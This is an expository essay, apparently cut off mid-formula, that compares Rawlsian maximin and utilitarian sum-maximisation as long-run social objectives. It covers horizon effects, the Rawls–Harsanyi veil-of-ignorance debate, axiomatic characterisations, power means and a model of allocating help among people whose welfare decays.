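# Rawlsian Maximin and Utilitarian Sum-Maximisation as Long-Run Social Objectives: How the Ranking Depends on the Time Horizon

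## The two objectives and what it means to judge them over time

Maximin and utilitarian sum-maximisation are two objectives that a society, or a planner acting for it, can use to rank the outcomes open to it. Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off member, while sum-maximisation ranks them by total welfare, however it is distributed. Economists drew maximin from the work of John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Sum-maximisation goes back to the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick.

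Researchers have traditionally applied both formulas at a single point in time, as *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) notes, leaving out what people received before and what they can expect later. But a policy's effects can change over time. It may leave people much worse off in its early years and make up for the loss later, or it may help some people at once while others gradually become worse off. The ranking of two policies can therefore depend on the horizon, which is the number of periods counted.

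### What each objective compares

A welfare level is a number for how well off a person is at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states the two objectives as rules for comparing lists of such numbers. By maximin, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the lowest level in x is at least as high as the lowest level in y. By the sum, x is at least as good as y if the levels in x add up to at least as much as those in y. For a fixed population the average gives the same ranking as the sum. (Rawls himself compared people by their primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, so maximin in welfare is an adaptation of Rawls's principle.)

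Maximin treats (2, 4) and (2, 9) as equally good because the worst-off person gets 2 in both. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on, so it ranks (2, 9) higher. Rawls endorsed this refinement. Under leximin, unlike maximin, a change that helps someone and harms nobody always counts as an improvement.

Maximin requires only the order of people's welfare levels, whereas the sum also requires the sizes of the gaps between them. For example, two people could have welfare levels of (8, 2) or (4, 4). The sum ranks (8, 2) higher, 10 against 8, and maximin ranks (4, 4) higher, 4 against 2. If we relabel the levels in the same way for both people, so that 2 becomes 1, 4 stays 4 and 8 becomes 5, their order is unchanged. Maximin therefore still ranks (4, 4) higher, 4 against 1, but the totals are now 6 and 8, so the sum ranks (4, 4) higher too.

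Adding 10 to the second person's original level in both distributions gives (8, 12) and (4, 14). Each person's gain or loss from switching between the distributions stays the same, and the sum still puts the first distribution ahead by 2. But the first person is now the worst-off in both, with 8 in the first distribution and 4 in the second, so the maximin ranking reverses.

So maximin requires comparisons of levels between people (is she worse off than he is?), and the sum requires comparisons of differences (does she gain more than he loses?). D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, turned these two kinds of relabelling into axioms. They assumed that the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare in those two, that a change which helps someone and harms nobody is an improvement, and that names do not matter. Under these assumptions,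 the sum is the only rule whose ranking stays the same when each person's zero point shifts by any amount and everyone's unit changes by the same factor. Leximin is the only rule whose ranking stays the same under every order-preserving relabelling applied to everyone alike, provided two further conditions hold: people whom the choice does not affect do not influence it, and the rule is not leximin's mirror image, which favours the best-off. The sum also meets these two conditions, so the formal disagreement between the two objectives is about which comparisons between people the planner may use.

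Whether every acceptable objective needs interpersonal comparisons is disputed. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) concedes that the claim is false on a narrow reading but defends it on a broader one. Maximin and the sum certainly need them, and comparing the two on the same numbers requires a scale on which both levels and differences are comparable. A total over eight periods also makes sense only if a unit of welfare is the same size in every period.

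### Two people, two policies

Suppose a society of two people must choose between two policies. Policy R gives each person a level of 4 for five periods and 7 in every period after that. Policy U gives the first person 8 and the second person 2 in every period.

By maximin, R is better at every horizon. The worst-off person has 4 and later 7 under R, and 2 under U. Adding up each person's periods before looking for the minimum makes no difference to the verdict. The cumulative sum behaves differently:

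| Horizon T | Total under R | Total under U | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | U |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | U |
| 6 | 54 | 60 | U |
| 7 | 68 | 70 | U |
| 8 | 82 | 80 | R |
| 20 | 250 | 200 | R |

R falls behind U by 2 in each of the first five periods, so it is 10 behind after period 5. It then gains 4 a period and passes U in its third period at (7, 7). The five periods at (4, 4) are the transient, the early stretch before the path's long-run behaviour sets in. The crossing time, the first horizon at which the ranking changes, is T = 8.

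The first person does worse under R at every horizon, even after the crossing. After eight periods, that person has accumulated 41 under R and would have had 64 under U, while the second person has 41 instead of 16. The sum is higher under R because the second person's gain of 25 exceeds the first person's loss of 23.

### Ways of scoring a path

The cumulative total is one of several scores, and the others can give a different crossing time or none at all. The results for R and U are as follows:

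- The cumulative total adds every person's level in every period up to T. U leads until T = 7 and R from T = 8.
- The final level counts only the last period. By the sum of final levels U leads until T = 5 (10 against 8) and R from T = 6 (14 against 10).
- The lowest level ever reached is 4 under R and 2 under U, so R leads at every horizon.
- The discounted total gives later periods less weight, and a steep enough discount keeps U ahead for ever.
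- The long-run growth rate is the limit of a person's total change in welfare divided by elapsed time. Here it is zero under both policies, a tie.

R and U tie even though R ends up so far ahead, because nobody's level keeps rising, and a change of a few units divided by an ever longer time approaches zero. The growth rate suits models in which welfare accumulates like savings. If the numbers in the example were additions to such a stock, the rate would be 7 per person under R and an average of 5 under U. So we need to know whether a model's welfare number measures a stock or what a person enjoys in each period before we can interpret its growth rate.

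Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, use this score, averaged over individuals, to compare policies that direct scarce help to different people. No finite transient can affect the score, which is an advantage, but for the same reason it does not reflect any loss that stays bounded. A policy could leave everyone a thousand units lower for ever and have the same growth rate. Because their simulations are finite, they compute the growth rate up to time t, which ranks policies that start from the same levels in the same order as the average level at time t. When two policies' curves cross in a plot of this rate, one has caught up with the other in level, but making up the welfare it lost along the way takes longer. In the two-person example, this is the gap between T = 6 and T = 8.

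How often outcomes are scored also matters. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. The first plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The second sends 10,000 a month to each country throughout. Both plans give each country 40,000 in total, so a score taken only at the end ranks them equally. At the end of each month, the smaller of the two countries' cumulative totals is 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000 under the first plan, and 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 under the second. Maximin applied monthly therefore ranks the second plan higher in the first three months, while the sum ranks the plans equally throughout because their combined deliveries are the same every month. The paper accordingly defines the best policy only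 relative to a chosen score and a chosen horizon (or the limit as the horizon grows).

The ranking can also depend on whether one combines people or times first. The philosopher John Broome, in *The value of living longer*, distinguishes a snapshot approach, which values the whole population at each date and then combines the dates, from a people approach, which values each life as a whole and then combines the lives. In *Population, separability, and discounting*, he says that practising economists mostly take the snapshot approach. The order does not affect an undiscounted sum, because the total is the same either way, but it can change the maximin ranking. Suppose two people take turns being better off, with (8, 2) in one period and (2, 8) in the next, and compare that with (4, 4) in both. If maximin is applied to each period, equality is better, because the worst-off person has 4 rather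 than 2. If it is applied to each person's total over both periods, turn-taking is better, because each person has 10 rather than 8.

### Objective, rule and measure

A planner's objective is what they ultimately care about, which is different from the day-to-day rule they use to decide what to do next. Utilitarians have long distinguished the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, the view that rightness depends on consequences, quotes Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denying that people must calculate total welfare before each act. Total welfare was their criterion of a right act, and they left open how best to meet it. The entry compares this to investing, where the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund rather than choose stocks.

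Three simple rules for dividing help among people matter most. The worst-off-first rule gives each period's help to those with the lowest current welfare, and the best-off-first rule gives it to those with the highest. The largest-gain-first rule gives it to those for whom it makes the biggest immediate difference, counting any fall in welfare it prevents. Wu and colleagues call the worst-off-first rule Rawlsian and the other two utilitarian. These labels can mislead, because all three rules are based only on the current period, while both objectives can also take later periods into account.

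For a fixed horizon T, let p* be the policy with the largest expected T-period sum among all those open to the planner, including rules that react to whatever has happened so far. The worst-off-first rule is one of these policies, so its expected T-period sum is at most that of p*, however welfare grows or decays. If worst-off-first is itself the best policy by this measure, a planner who maximises the expected T-period sum will follow it.

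A fair comparison gives both policies the same budget, information and time horizon. The guarantee holds on average over chance, so another policy may still do better in a lucky run. The horizon matters because the ranking can change with it. In the two-person example, U maximises the sum for T = 7, but at T = 8 it gives 80 and R gives 82.

A Rawlsian policy can therefore beat a utilitarian one on total welfare only if the utilitarian is not maximising that total. In Wu and colleagues' work, the utilitarian is short-sighted and picks the person with the largest treatment effect at each step. In the two-person example, suppose that (7, 7) becomes available only after five periods at (4, 4). A planner who compares only the current period's totals sees 10 against 8, chooses U every period, and never reaches (7, 7). After eight periods, this planner's total is 80, compared with 82 under R. A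 planner who added up all eight periods in advance would have chosen R.

Economists and computer scientists have also studied the far-sighted planner. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) treats social choice as a sequence of linked decisions and characterises the policies that maximise long-run utilitarian reward. Some standard principles fail in that setting, most prominently the Pareto principle applied to each decision separately. For example, both people might prefer (5, 5) to (4, 4) this period, but choosing (5, 5) leaves both worse off over time if only (4, 4) could lead to (7, 7).

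The same caution applies to maximin, because a rule of helping the worst-off person now does not guarantee that the worst-off person will be as well off as possible later. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) found a related failure among trained decision-making agents in a simulated society. Agents that followed equality of opportunity at each decision harmed long-run equity, and agents that simply maximised utility harmed it equally. Only a design built on equality of outcome closed the wealth gap.

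The measure is the score by which an observer judges the result, and it need not match the objective that motivated the rule. Wu and colleagues judge every rule by average long-run growth, which is a utilitarian measure. If worst-off-first scores highest, someone who cares about total welfare has a reason to follow it. That result would not show whether maximin is the right objective, and a committed Rawlsian would have no reason to abandon maximin if the rule scored lower.

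### The same people, or one generation after another

A row of numbers such as (4, 4), (4, 4), (7, 7) can describe two people living through three periods, or three pairs of people who each live for one period. Wu and colleagues model the first case, with the same N individuals present at every step and no births or deaths. Most work on saving and on the distant future deals with the second case.

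Whether the same people live through every period can reverse a maximin ranking. Suppose a harsher version of policy R gives (1, 1) for five periods and (7, 7) afterwards, while U still gives (8, 2) in every period. If the same two people live through all the periods, each has a total of 19 after seven periods under the harsher policy, while the second person under U has 14, so maximin over whole lives ranks the harsher policy higher. If each period brings a new pair, the members of the first five pairs get only 1 each under the harsher policy. The worst-off person under U gets 2, so maximin ranks U higher at every horizon. The sum is the same in both cases and favours the harsher policy from T = 16.

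Broome disputes that indifference. He imagines two histories in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all at the same constant level of wellbeing, but in one history each person lives twice as long. Snapshots of the two histories are identical at every date, so the histories have the same sum over all dates and the same date-by-date minimum. Broome holds that the history with longer lives is surely better, so he rejects the snapshot approach. A defender of the plain sum has to reply that replacing a person with an equally happy newcomer loses nothing.

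Many economists avoid the problem by making the lifetime the basic unit. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, treat utility as an index of well-being over a whole life, with length of life as one component, and rank complete histories of the world from the remote past to the distant future. Under the sum, the ranking of changes that affect only one generation does not depend on how well off the others are. Plain maximin lacks this property. If some past generation lived at a level of 1 and nobody later will fall that low, the minimum is 1 whatever the living do, and all their options tie. Leximin still ranks those options, because the past generation's levels are the same in each and cancel out.

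Over successive generations, policy can also change how many people are born. Total and average welfare can then rank policies differently, since a larger population may have more welfare in total but less per person.

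## The arguments for maximin and for the sum

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), and Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, use nearly the same thought experiment to defend different objectives. Both imagine people choosing how to organise their society without knowing which place in it they will occupy. Rawls concludes that they would choose the society whose worst-off position is best, while Harsanyi concludes that they would choose the one with the highest average utility, which gives the same ranking as the sum when the population is fixed.

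### Rawls's original position

Rawls calls the imagined situation the original position. The people in it want to advance their own interests, but a "veil of ignorance" hides their talents, social position and aims from them. They know general facts about economics and psychology, and they must agree, once and for all, on the principles that will govern their society.

The parties begin with equal shares, because nobody behind the veil of ignorance can expect more or has a reason to accept less. But some inequalities, such as higher pay for people who undergo long training, may leave everyone better off than equality would. The parties do not envy one another, so they have no reason to forbid such inequalities. Anyone who would lose by an inequality can insist on equal shares, so those who gain least have a kind of veto. This leads to the difference principle, which permits social and economic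 inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. The principle ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and the parties may not trade either away for income.

The difference principle is narrower than maximin in welfare. It compares people by their primary goods, and it applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, rather than to single decisions. The worst-off-first rule therefore differs from anything Rawls defended.

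Decision theorists also use "maximin" for a rule of individual choice under uncertainty, that of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls grants that this is a poor rule in general. He thinks it becomes reasonable when the chooser has no sound basis for probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum the rule secures, and faces alternatives with outcomes that are hard to accept. He argues that the original position has all three features to a high degree. The parties don't know their own place in society or which kinds of society are likely. His principles guarantee them their liberties and a satisfactory standard of living. Under the principle of utility, they might live in a society that restricts their liberty because others gain more from the restriction than they lose.

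Rawls also gives an example of how badly the rule can do when these features are missing. One option yields 0 or n, and the other yields 1/n or 1. Maximin selects the second option for every n. When n is 100, the chooser gives up a chance at 100 to guarantee at least 0.01. Rawls replies that real institutions do not offer such choices. Under equal liberties and open access to positions, he expects gains for the better-off to come with gains for the worst-off.

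In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow doubted this, pointing out that a government can easily help the rich at the expense of the poor by cutting both top income taxes and welfare payments. And if everyone's satisfaction did rise together, the same policies would be best under maximin and the sum, so the assumption that protects maximin from its worst cases would also remove the practical reason for preferring it.

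Rawls also argues from what he calls the strains of commitment. People who make an agreement in good faith must expect to be able to keep it whatever happens, and Rawls doubts that anyone could promise to accept a lifetime of lost freedom so that others might enjoy a greater good. As *The Strains of Commitment* notes, this argument does not depend on maximin being a rational way to gamble. It does depend on a claim about human psychology, and it seems to support something weaker than maximin. A society that maximised the sum while guaranteeing everyone a tolerable minimum would also avoid the outcomes that people could not promise to accept.

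### Equal chances of being anyone

Harsanyi had used a veil in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls first wrote about it. In his version, the chooser assumes an equal chance of being each of the n members of society and maximises expected utility. If the members' utilities are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the value of a society to the chooser is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

which is average utility. Offered the distributions (8, 2) and (4, 4), the chooser expects 5 from the first and 4 from the second and takes the first.

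These are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers fitted to a person's choices among gambles so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between a welfare level of 4 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 16. We can then assign the levels 0, 4 and 16 the utilities 0, 2 and 4, since 2 is halfway between 0 and 4. This person is quite averse to risk, and the utilities already reflect that. A chooser who maximises average utility behind the veil is therefore not indifferent to risk, a point that Arrow pressed against Rawls.

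Rawls makes two main objections. First, the parties would be assigning equal probabilities only because they had no information, and he thinks that is too weak a basis for a decision that will bind their descendants. Second, the average combines the aims of different people. In a normal expectation, the utility of each outcome depends on the chooser's own preferences, but here each u reflects the preferences of whoever the chooser might turn out to be. The chooser would need to have no aims of their own, whereas Rawls's parties know that they have fundamental interests to protect, even if they do not know what those interests are.

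In reply to the first objection, Harsanyi offers a choice between two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if that candidate does not. Anyone who takes the first acts as if the probability of a win were at least one half, and anyone who takes the second acts as if it were at most one half. So he thinks people cannot avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst case were nearly certain, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that. His answer to the second objection is that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. With your biology and life history I would have your utility function, so comparing us amounts to comparing two possible conditions of one person.

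The bets show that a choice can reveal a probability, but not that the right probability behind the veil is 1/n. For that, Harsanyi appeals to the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. He also allows another reading, on which equal chances express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. On that reading the probabilities are a moral assumption, which is close to Rawls's complaint that they indirectly stipulate the utility principle. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler 2018) similarly traces the whole debate to different moral ideals, with Rawls modelling autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and Harsanyi modelling impersonality.

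### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument, from 1955, needs no veil. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises for a fixed population:

- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person obeys expected utility theory.
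- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys it too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the Pareto principle applied before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.)

It follows that the overall ranking is the ranking by a sum of individual utilities, provided that we choose each person's utility scale suitably.

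A small example shows why maximin does not fit these premises. Suppose a risky policy gives two people (10, 0) if a coin lands heads and (0, 10) if it lands tails, while a safe policy gives them (4, 4) either way, where the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Each person expects 5 from the risky policy and 4 from the safe one, so the risky policy is better by the Pareto premise. A planner who applies maximin to the final results violates that premise by preferring the safe policy, because the risky one leaves someone with 0 however the coin lands. A planner who applies maximin to people's expectations prefers the risky policy, but would also prefer (4, 4) to either of its possible results. This combination of preferences violates expected utility theory. The sum avoids both problems because the risky policy totals 10 and the safe one 8, both before and after the toss. The arithmetic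 is the same as in the earlier example of two people taking turns at being better off, with chance in place of time.

The theorem does not determine the weights, because the choice of scales can make one person's utility count for more than another's. As *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes, one can add the assumption that everyone counts equally, but Harsanyi thought the equal-chance argument already supplied it. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the Pareto principle is violated only slightly, the resulting rule is still close to a weighted sum.

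One objection to the premises concerns fairness. If a single indivisible good can go to either of two equally deserving people, many of us think it fairer to toss a coin than to give it to the first. Yet a planner who obeys expected utility theory and is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also be indifferent between either outcome and the coin toss. Anyone who prefers the coin toss for its fairness therefore rejects the second premise, at least if the outcomes describe only who gets the good. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces this debate over distributional equity to a 1967 paper by the economist Peter Diamond.

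Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise a different objection. They accept the theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism, because it adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which need not be welfare. Suppose two people both have the attitude to risk described above, with utilities of 0, 2 and 4 for welfare levels of 0, 4 and 16. Total welfare is 16 in (16, 0) and 8 in (4, 4), but total utility is 4 in both, so the planner is indifferent. Greaves replies that the early utilitarians had no precise scale of welfare that Harsanyi could have got wrong. In her view, words such as "well-being" left the scale partly undetermined, and choices under risk are a legitimate way to fix it. If she is right, the dispute is largely about words, but a comparison of totals still has to specify which scale it uses.

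The theorem also relies on everyone accepting the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that when the probabilities are given, a society can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the facts are known, but not in general when people hold different beliefs. This limits the argument especially over long horizons, since people seldom agree on the odds of events a century away.

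### Harsanyi's counterexamples and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi attacks maximin both as a rule for individual choice and as a rule of justice. Against the first use, he imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight, which might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker compares only the worst outcomes, a poor job and death, and so must turn down the Chicago job, however small the risk and however much better the job. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street.

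To make his case about justice, Harsanyi imagines a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully if treated. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. He argues that the difference principle would require treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, while utilitarianism and common sense favour treating the patient who would benefit far more.

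Whether maximin has this consequence depends on what we measure. If we count only the years each patient has left, the untreated patient gets roughly zero in either case. The options are then equal under maximin, while leximin favours the healthy patient, because 30 years is more than half a year. If we count whole lives, and the cancer makes the second patient's life the worse one with or without the drug, then maximin gives that patient the drug. The example is most damaging to the worst-off-first rule, under which we choose whom to help before considering what the help will achieve. A case from Arrow avoids the ambiguity. In it, a medical procedure keeps some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Maximin would seem to require the procedure as long as the others remain better off than the patients.

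Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answers that the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he offers reasons for the first that do not rely on the second. The Chicago example is therefore not an objection to the criterion of equity. He replies to the doctor example that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", intended for institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients.

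In a postscript, Harsanyi calls this defence "singularly inept". The doctor's choice becomes one of national policy, affecting hundreds of thousands of people, if we ask whether a health service should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. Harsanyi also asks how many people must be involved before the moral principles are supposed to change. His reply is effective against the idea that size alone matters, but less so against Rawls's view that the basic structure is special because it shapes people's lifelong prospects and they cannot easily leave it. Even so, a health service probably belongs to that structure, so Rawls would have to accept the unwelcome conclusion that the most hopelessly ill take priority, or show that his other principles prevent it.

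### The axioms that separate the two

Social choice theorists have tried to locate the disagreement more exactly by finding the conditions that both objectives satisfy and the one that divides them. Two of the conditions from the previous section are called anonymity (the ranking does not depend on who holds which position) and strong Pareto (a change that helps someone and harms nobody is an improvement). Leximin and the sum satisfy both, while plain maximin satisfies only anonymity.

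D'Aspremont and Gevers also showed that leximin and the sum can be characterised by sets of axioms that differ in only one. According to the summary in *A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023), adding an axiom of extreme equity to the shared conditions gives leximin, while adding invariance to separate shifts in each person's zero point gives the sum.

The best-known equity axiom of this kind is due to the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose one person is worse off than another in both of two options, and everyone else is unaffected. Hammond equity makes the option that is better for the worse-off person at least as good, however much the other person loses. For two people, this is enough to derive leximin. Compare (1, 100) with (2, 3):

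1. By Hammond equity, (1.5, 2.5) is at least as good as (1, 100), because the worse-off person gains and remains the worse-off.
2. By strong Pareto, (2, 3) is better than (1.5, 2.5).
3. So (2, 3) is better than (1, 100).

The same steps work whenever one option has the higher minimum and the lower maximum. If the option with the higher minimum also has at least as high a maximum, strong Pareto ranks it above the other, using anonymity to reorder the names where needed. Strong Pareto also breaks ties between equal minimums, which gives leximin.

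The sum follows just as quickly from invariance to separate shifts. The distributions (8, 2) and (4, 6) have the same total. Adding 2 to the second person's level in both gives (8, 4) and (4, 8). These differ only in who gets which level, so by anonymity they are equally good, and by invariance the original pair is too. A suitable shift exists for any two distributions with equal totals. If the totals differ, the distribution with the larger total is better by strong Pareto. For instance, (4, 6) is better than (4, 4), and (8, 2) is as good as (4, 6), so (8, 2) is also better than (4, 4).

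Neither derivation forces anyone to accept its objective. Hammond equity already contains most of what critics of maximin dislike, since it lets a gain of half a unit outweigh a loss of 97.5. Invariance to separate shifts rules out considering who is worse off. Someone who wants to give the worse-off extra weight but not absolute priority will reject both axioms.

Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos offer another pair of axioms, this time for maximin itself, which bring back the question of probabilities. They consider rules that select the best option or options. Maximin and the sum both always select something, treat people alike, respect unanimity and satisfy a continuity condition. Now suppose two people must decide where to work before they know the weather, and the rule selects the same place for sunshine as for rain. It seems the rule should also select that place when the weather is unknown.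 If they have a forecast, they can average each person's utility over the two kinds of weather, and requiring the rule to be consistent with that average yields the sum. If they have no idea of the odds, they can take each person's lower utility instead, and requiring consistency with that worst case yields maximin.

The coin-toss example illustrates both results. Maximin selects the safe policy whether the coin lands heads or tails, but it selects the risky policy, 5 against 4, when we average each person's utility over the two outcomes. The sum selects the risky policy for either outcome, 10 against 8. But each person's worst case under that policy is 0, so the sum selects the safe policy, 8 against 0, when we add up the worst cases. Which kind of consistency we should want depends largely on whether we think the parties have usable probabilities, which was the first point on which Rawls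 and Harsanyi disagreed.

### Between the sum and the minimum

A planner does not have to choose one extreme or the other. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes a family of objectives called power means, which runs from the average to the minimum. For n people with equal weights and welfare levels s₁, …, sₙ, the power mean is

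Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 it is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their levels, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest level. Lower values of p thus give more weight to the worse-off. The distributions (8, 2) and (4, 4) change places at exactly p = 0:

| Value of p | (8, 2) | (4, 4) | Better |
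|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 5 | 4 | (8, 2) |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 4 | (8, 2) |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 4 | 4 | tie |
| −1 | 3.2 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 2 | 4 | (4, 4) |

Arrow derived the power means with negative p from choice behind the veil of ignorance. He supposed that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of −U⁻ᵃ, where U is a positive number representing how good a position is and a measures aversion to risk. Maximising expected utility then gives the same ranking as the power mean with p = −a. As a grows without limit, this mean approaches the minimum. So maximin, "far from being opposed to average utilitarianism", is the limiting case of it in which the chooser is infinitely averse to risk.

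Rawls partly accepts this. He writes that reasonable risk aversion in the original position might bring the utilitarian weighting so close to the difference principle that the difference principle's simplicity would decide between them. But he denies that his argument depends on people being unusually cautious, since the veil of ignorance also hides their attitudes to risk.

Even a very low p differs from maximin. Suppose a policy raises one person from 1 to 1.01 and lowers each of the others from 3 to 2. With p = −10, already an extreme degree of aversion, the policy is an improvement if there are 98 others but not if there are 99. Under maximin, it is an improvement even if there are a million others. At every finite p, enough moderate losses can outweigh a small gain to the worst-off, but this is not so in the maximin limit. Harsanyi's and Arrow's medical cases are therefore objections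 to maximin but not to strong priority for the worse-off.

The formula also requires welfare levels that are not negative, whereas the sum and the minimum work for any numbers. When p is zero or less, a single person with zero welfare brings the whole mean to zero.

### What people choose behind a veil

Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey tested the thought experiment in *Choices of Principles of Distributive Justice in Experimental Groups* (1987). They placed undergraduates at American universities in a simulated original position, where groups had to agree on a principle for distributing income. The options included maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, and maximising the average subject to a guaranteed floor. The groups favoured the average with a floor. Maximising the lowest income was by far the least popular principle, and fewer than 5% of participants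 ranked it first.

The favoured principle can select a different option from both maximin and the sum. Suppose the options are (4, 4), (10, 3) and (20, 1). Maximin selects the first and the sum selects the third. With a floor of 3, the favoured principle selects the second, which has the highest average of the options that meet the floor.

The result counts against Rawls's prediction about what people would agree to, and also against Harsanyi's, since most participants did not want the unrestricted average either. It fits Rawls's reasons better than his conclusion. Someone who wants a satisfactory minimum and cares little for gains above it has a reason to insist on a floor, as does someone who fears an intolerable outcome, but neither has an obvious reason to keep raising the floor however much everyone else loses. But students in a laboratory were not choosing the terms of their whole lives,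 and Rawls's case for caution depends on stakes of that size. Majority support for a principle also would not show that the principle is just.

### When choices have later effects

All of these arguments take the options as given. The parties behind the veil compare societies whose outcomes are already specified, and the axioms are conditions on how to rank given lists of welfare levels. If each list covers people's whole lives, including every later effect of a policy, the arguments apply to long-run choices without change. But then someone has to work out the lists, and the ranking can depend on how far into the future they extend.

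The earlier policies R (4 each for five periods, then 7 each) and U (8 and 2 throughout) show how the horizon interacts with the weight on the worse-off. Suppose we add up each person's welfare to the horizon T and take the power mean of the two totals, with exponent p. With p = 1, R first leads at T = 8, as before. With p = 1/2, the policies tie at T = 6 and R leads from T = 7. With p = 0, they tie for the first five periods and R leads from T = 6. With any negative p, R leads from the start. So two planners can disagree about R and U at a horizon of seven periods and agree at eight, without either changing their view about equality. If the static arguments succeed, they determine which p to use, but when the disagreement ends also depends on how welfare develops.

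Rawls considers time in places. He treats saving for later generations under a separate principle. He also rejects the economist Francis Edgeworth's argument that maximising utility on every occasion would benefit each person over many decisions. Rawls objects that large decisions can permanently change people's positions. His claim that the fortunes of the worst-off rise with those of the better-off also partly concerns time. The gains of the better-off might take many years to reach the worst-off, or help for the worst-off might take many years to raise the total. An axiom about finished distributions cannot establish whether either happens, because both depend on how much a person's welfare rises with help and how quickly it falls without it.

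## A model of dividing scarce help among people whose welfare decays

Radner and Rothschild (1975), in *On the allocation of effort*, built a model around these two rates. In it, a manager supervises several activities but can work on only one at a time. The activity the manager works on tends to improve, while the others tend to deteriorate. Wu and colleagues later replaced the activities with people and the manager's attention with a planner's help. In the original model the rates are fixed, and simple algebra is enough to compare the long-run effects of different rules.

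### Returns and decays

In each period, the planner gives one unit of help to one of N people. If person i receives it, that person's welfare rises by fᵢ on average (the return). If not, it falls by gᵢ on average (the decay). Both numbers are positive, and neither depends on the person's current welfare. The actual changes are random, so a person's welfare can fall even in a period when they get help. Radner, in *Satisficing*, assumes that luck is independent from one activity (here, one person) to another and that no single change exceeds a fixed size.

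Let aᵢ be 1 if person i gets this period's help and 0 if not. The expected change in that person's welfare is then

aᵢfᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)gᵢ = aᵢ(fᵢ + gᵢ) − gᵢ.

On the right-hand side, each person i loses gᵢ every period, and help adds fᵢ + gᵢ. Under the largest-gain-first rule, help therefore goes to the person with the highest fᵢ + gᵢ.

Radner and Rothschild called the worst-off-first rule "putting out fires" and the best-off-first rule "staying with a winner". Radner describes the first as common among managers, who attend only to whatever is giving the most trouble. A planner can follow either rule without knowing anyone's return or decay, because both depend only on current welfare levels.

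### How much help is enough

Suppose person i receives help in a share pᵢ of all periods. That person's welfare then changes by pᵢ(fᵢ + gᵢ) − gᵢ per period on average, which is zero when

pᵢ = gᵢ / (fᵢ + gᵢ).

This is the share of the planner's time needed to hold person i steady. Seshadri and Shapira give this explanation for a manager's projects in *Managerial Allocation of Time and Effort*. Someone with a return of 3 and a decay of 1 needs help in a quarter of all periods. If the shares add up to less than one, the planner has help to spare, but if they exceed one, no timetable can hold everyone steady.

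We can turn the spare help into a growth rate in three steps:

1. Divide each person's welfare level by fᵢ + gᵢ. On this new scale, help adds exactly 1 to anyone's level, and everyone loses gᵢ / (fᵢ + gᵢ) per period.
2. Add up the rescaled levels. Since one person gets help in each period, the expected change in this sum is 1 minus the sum of all the gᵢ / (fᵢ + gᵢ), whoever that person is.
3. Divide by the sum of all the 1 / (fᵢ + gᵢ), which turns the sum into a weighted average of the original levels, with weights that add up to one.

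The expected change in this weighted average per period is

ζ = (1 − Σ gᵢ/(fᵢ + gᵢ)) / Σ 1/(fᵢ + gᵢ),

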